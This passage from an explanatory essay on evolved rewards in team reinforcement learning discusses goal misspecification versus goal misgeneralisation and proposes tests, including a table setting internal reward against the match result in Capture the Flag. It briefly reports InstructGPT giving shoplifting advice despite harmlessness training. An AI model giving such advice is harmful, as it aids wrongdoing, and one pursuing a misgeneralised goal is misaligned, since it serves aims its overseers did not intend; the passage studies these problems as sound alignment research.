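The partner was reliable throughout training, just as opponents' habits stay fixed in a population that rarely changes its style. Training with a wider range of partners is the obvious remedy, but designers have to think of the right kinds of variety in advance. Agents that learn together can also create new situations for one another. *What is inner alignment?* makes a similar point with an imagined language model that plays board games against people. If its rude language drives some of them away, the remaining players may choose games whose aims it misunderstands. The essay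 proposes retraining on the new situations with a reward that people trust in those situations. That is easier in a game with a clear result than in a task where nobody knows how to score new situations.

### Which link has broken?

An agent that does something unwanted may have a bad reward, or it may have learned the wrong goal from a good one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the first failure goal misspecification and the second goal misgeneralisation, and notes that both can happen at once. Evolved rewards complicate the distinction because either the internal reward or the match result might count as the correct standard for training.

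Suppose a Capture the Flag team leads by one with a minute left, and both players leave their base to try for another capture. If the internal reward favors attacking over defending here, the agents are doing what they were trained to do, and the problem is in the weights. If it favors defending, the agents have either misjudged the danger or learned to chase flags regardless. When the reward is readable, researchers can check which case applies by estimating how much reward each choice would bring.

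Without a readable reward, it can be impossible to tell whether bad behaviour comes from the reward itself or from how the agent generalised from its training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have generalised badly from harmless questions. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such advice. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

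An agent's goal still needs checking as the agent becomes more skilled. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is good, a better model of the world can lead it more efficiently to the wrong outcome. A team that values captures too highly could become harder to beat in most matches but also lose narrow leads more often.

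### Tests that could tell

New agents could be trained from scratch on the frozen final weights. The result would be easy to interpret if they learned well. If they learned badly, the weights might suit only the agents they evolved with, or they might suit experts but not beginners. Training a second group with new networks on the original sequence of weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

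The 2017 study of population-based training froze other hyperparameters in this way, and Urgun did something similar with GARDEN's reward program. Neither the Capture the Flag study nor the 2019 football study reported such a test of its evolved reward weights.

If researchers changed only the penalty for conceding in copies of one agent and kept training them, the result would depend on how the opponents were trained. If the opponents stay frozen, the test measures how one agent adapts to the new weight. If the whole population gets the new weight, every team may defend more and attack less, so teams rarely concede and the penalty seldom applies. A large effect on a single agent could then look small across the population.

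Wurman and colleagues came close to this with the collision penalties in Gran Turismo, and OpenAI came close with team spirit and the discount factor. Neither the Capture the Flag study nor the 2019 football study did this with an evolved penalty for conceding.

**Setting reward against winning.** The most direct way to study which goal an agent pursues is to put it in a situation where its internal reward and the match result favour different choices. The fetch test in Capture the Flag did not do this, because collecting more flags never put the win at risk. The table shows two situations that would. It uses invented odds and assumes a penalty of 0.5 for conceding and time for at most one more capture.

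| | One capture ahead | One capture behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of scoring and conceding when attacking | 50% and 40% | 25% and 60% |
| Chances of scoring and conceding when defending | 20% and 5% | 5% and 5% |
| Expected internal reward from attacking | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Expected internal reward from defending | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Better choice for the internal reward | Attack | Defend |
| Better choice for the result | Defend | Attack |

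An agent that pursues wins should defend when ahead and attack when behind, while one that pursues its internal reward should do the reverse. If the agent attacks in both situations, it may simply have learned to run for flags, and if it defends in both, it may have learned to guard its base. A test with only one of these situations could not distinguish all four explanations.

Langosco, Shah and their colleagues ran tests of this general kind, mostly with a single agent, by separating the rewarded goal from a substitute. No published test has set an evolved internal reward against the match result in this way in the team games described here. Researchers would first need to estimate the real odds by having scripted players attack and defend many times, and calculate the agent's expected reward using its own discount factor. They would also need to run each match from the start, so that the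 agent could observe the earlier captures and have a chance to know the score.

An agent that kept attacking when ahead might also just be bad at defending. To check, researchers could briefly train a copy of it with rewards based only on the game's result. If the copy quickly learned to protect a lead, the original could probably defend already, and its goal would be the more likely explanation for its attacks.
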